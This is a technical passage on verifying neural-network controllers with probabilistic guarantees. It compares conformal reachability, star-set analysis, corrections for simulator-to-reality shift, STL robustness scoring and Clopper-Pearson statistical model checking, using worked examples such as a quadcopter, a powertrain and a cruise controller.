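The hovering quadcopter example used 100 networks with 24 hidden neurons each, and the exact analysis took 1.43 seconds per network. For a longer flight with 5,000 steps, the analysis covered the last 4,501, using 451 trained networks and obtaining the others by interpolation. A powertrain model with 27 state variables and 4,000 steps still required the triangle relaxation because its starting set was too large for exact stars.

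Models other than ReLU networks can also serve as surrogates. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the errors of a model fitted by least squares, and propagates the sets of starting states and inputs as zonotopes. Propagation through a linear model never splits a set, but the model's errors can be large when the real system is strongly nonlinear. The paper proposes local models for different regions of the state space as future work.

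### Keeping the steps linked

A flowpipe can also support a temporal formula if its star preserves the link between steps. Take the sign-flipping system with noise w of standard deviation 0.1, so that x₀ = α and x₁ = −α + w. Suppose the surrogate has learned x₁ = −α exactly, and the largest error in 4,603 calibration runs is 0.38, which is a typical value. The enlarged star is then

x₀ = α, x₁ = −α + β, with |α| ≤ 1 and |β| ≤ 0.38.

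A point in the star can violate "eventually within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ −0.2" only if α < −0.2. Then −α is above 0.2, and the error can lower x₁ only to −0.18, so no point violates the formula. The formula therefore holds on at least 99.9 percent of new runs, with 99 percent confidence.

The 2024 method can preserve this link because one surrogate predicts the whole trajectory. *PCA-DDReach* combines the stars of its separate segments but gives each segment its own predicate variables. In its experiments each segment is a single step, so the combined star allows any predicted state at one step to occur with any at another. In the example, it would allow x₀ = −1 with x₁ = −1.38, leaving the formula undecided. Since all the small networks take the same starting state, an analyst could run them side by side as one network and keep α shared. The exact analysis would then have to combine their ReLU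 splits.

### When the real system differs from the simulator

The calibration runs usually come from a simulator, whereas the guarantee is meant for a real system. Hashemi and colleagues measure the difference by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation between the simulated and real score distributions is at most τ, a threshold with coverage 1 − ε in simulation has coverage of at least 1 − ε − τ in reality. To keep coverage of 1 − ε in reality, the 2025 study uses the higher rank

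ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + τ)⌉.

The powertrain test used 10,000 calibration runs and required 95 percent coverage. It set τ = 0.04 to allow for noise whose variance was 20 percent larger in the real system than in simulation. The correction raises the rank from 9,501 to 9,902.

The 2024 experiments tested the correction by increasing the noise after calibration. The last two columns show how often a new run's score stayed below the threshold.

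| System | Largest permitted shift τ | Required coverage | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.58% | 70.86% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 80.50% | 49.64% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.87% | 55.73% |

Without the correction, every threshold missed its required coverage. The quadcopter's flowpipe still contained all the test trajectories in both cases, probably because the triangle relaxation had made it larger than necessary. The oscillator's surrogate set was exact, and its uncorrected flowpipe contained only 56.52 percent of trajectories.

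The correction fails when τ is at least ε, because no rank is then high enough. A guarantee of high coverage is therefore very sensitive to simulator error. If the score is the absolute value of a single Gaussian error, increasing the standard deviation by 1 percent gives a total variation of about 0.005, five times the 0.001 limit for 99.9 percent coverage. Actual coverage would fall only from 99.9 to about 99.89 percent, but a bound based on total variation has to cover the worst change with the same total variation.

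The engineer must also know τ. In the 2024 experiments, the team estimated it from 300,000 trajectories of both the original and the changed system. Anyone with that many real trajectories could calibrate on them directly, without the correction.

### Robustness as the score

For a temporal formula, the score can be R = −ρ, where ρ is the formula's robustness on a run. With ℓ = m, the threshold is set by the lowest robustness in the calibration sample. Suppose the lowest value in 4,603 runs of the cruise controller with braking noise is 20 metres. Then, with 99 percent confidence, at least 99.9 percent of new runs have a robustness of 20 metres or more. If the lowest value were negative, this bound would not show that 99.9 percent of new runs satisfy the formula. A lower rank might still give a positive robustness threshold at a lower coverage, provided the engineer chose that rank before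 seeing the scores.

The sampling-based approach needs no surrogate, reachable sets or integrals, and the formula can have any structure. Computing the probability of G_[0,10] F_[0,5] p by inclusion-exclusion may require about 10²⁶ terms on each branch, but evaluating the formula's robustness takes only 65 comparisons per run. The conformal step doesn't need to model how states at different time steps depend on each other, because each run's robustness already reflects that dependence.

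The engineer can check several formulas on the same runs, but the chance of an error grows with the number of claims. To have 99 percent confidence that ten claims all hold, the engineer can set δ to 0.001 for each, which raises the sample from 4,603 runs to 6,905. Choosing the formula after looking at the runs would invalidate the guarantee. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists several studies that combine conformal inference with STL, including runtime verification under distribution shift.

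*pacSTL* computes reachable sets with a probabilistic guarantee and evaluates the formula on those sets. It finds the lowest and highest robustness of each predicate by optimisation, then combines these intervals according to the temporal operators. Changing the formula therefore does not require new trajectories, which matters for a monitor that must return results quickly. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues developed the method and tested it on a quadrotor flight and an encounter between ships.

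Like other checks that treat each step's set separately, this check can leave a formula undecided even if every run satisfies it. Scoring each run by its robustness would avoid this but would require a calculation over the whole sample for each new formula.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a formula holds by simulating runs and counting how many satisfy it. A Clopper-Pearson confidence interval turns the count into bounds on the true probability, using the binomial distribution directly rather than a Gaussian approximation. Statistical model checking uses the controller as a black box, so tanh networks, nonlinear plants and noise at every step need no special treatment.

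In the noise-free sign-flipping system, "eventually x ≥ 0.5" has probability 0.2848 given the input set. If 2,848 of 10,000 simulated runs satisfy it, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.276 to 0.294. A hundred times as many runs would make the interval about ten times narrower.

Clopper-Pearson and conformal inference with robustness as the score give the same lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies a formula. If k of m runs violate the formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound with confidence 1 − δ is the δ-quantile of a Beta(m − k, k + 1) distribution. With ℓ = m − k, this is Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ), the distribution in the conformal formula. If none of 4,603 runs violates the formula, both methods give a bound of 99.9 percent with 99 percent confidence. Using robustness also gives a margin by which the formula is satisfied. Counting violations is enough when the engineer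 only needs the probability, particularly for a formula that often fails.

For the cruise controller, 4,603 runs of 50 steps need 230,150 evaluations of a network with 100 neurons. This would take about five seconds at the speed of the random sampling on ACAS Xu, if simulating the cars adds little time. Unless the analysis uses an interval designed for repeated checks, the engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the interval looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

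### What sampling can miss

A ProbStar analysis needs the network's weights, a linear plant and a Gaussian distribution, while sampling needs only runs. But exact star analysis checks every starting state, and sampling can miss a small region where the controller fails. Suppose the sign-flipping system had a fault for α between 0.2 and 0.2001. Under the Gaussian used earlier, the probability of starting in this strip is 0.00008, so a sample of 4,603 runs would miss it about 70 percent of the time. The claim of 99.9 percent coverage would still be correct. An exact star analysis would find the fault and identify the starting states that cause it.

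Coverage also averages over starting states. A flowpipe with 99.9 percent coverage could miss every run from one small group of starts. If an operator or an attacker repeatedly chooses those starts, the calibration distribution no longer matches how the system is used. A ProbStar's probability also depends on the assumed distribution, but its polytopes don't, provided the analysis has not dropped unlikely branches. An engineer can therefore integrate a new Gaussian over the same polytopes, whereas a conformal threshold generally needs a new calibration sample.

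Ruling out rare failures by sampling takes many runs. For example, showing with 99 percent confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 4.6 billion runs without a failure.

For systems that permit some exact analysis, combining it with sampling would reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an engineer uses star sets to prove that every start outside a certain region is safe, and that a start falls in the region with probability at most 0.001. The engineer then needs to simulate only runs that start inside the region. If 4,603 such runs all satisfy the formula, then with 99 percent confidence, a run that starts in the region fails with probability at most 0.001, and the overall failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶. Sampling from the whole starting set would need about 4.6 million runs to reach the same bound.
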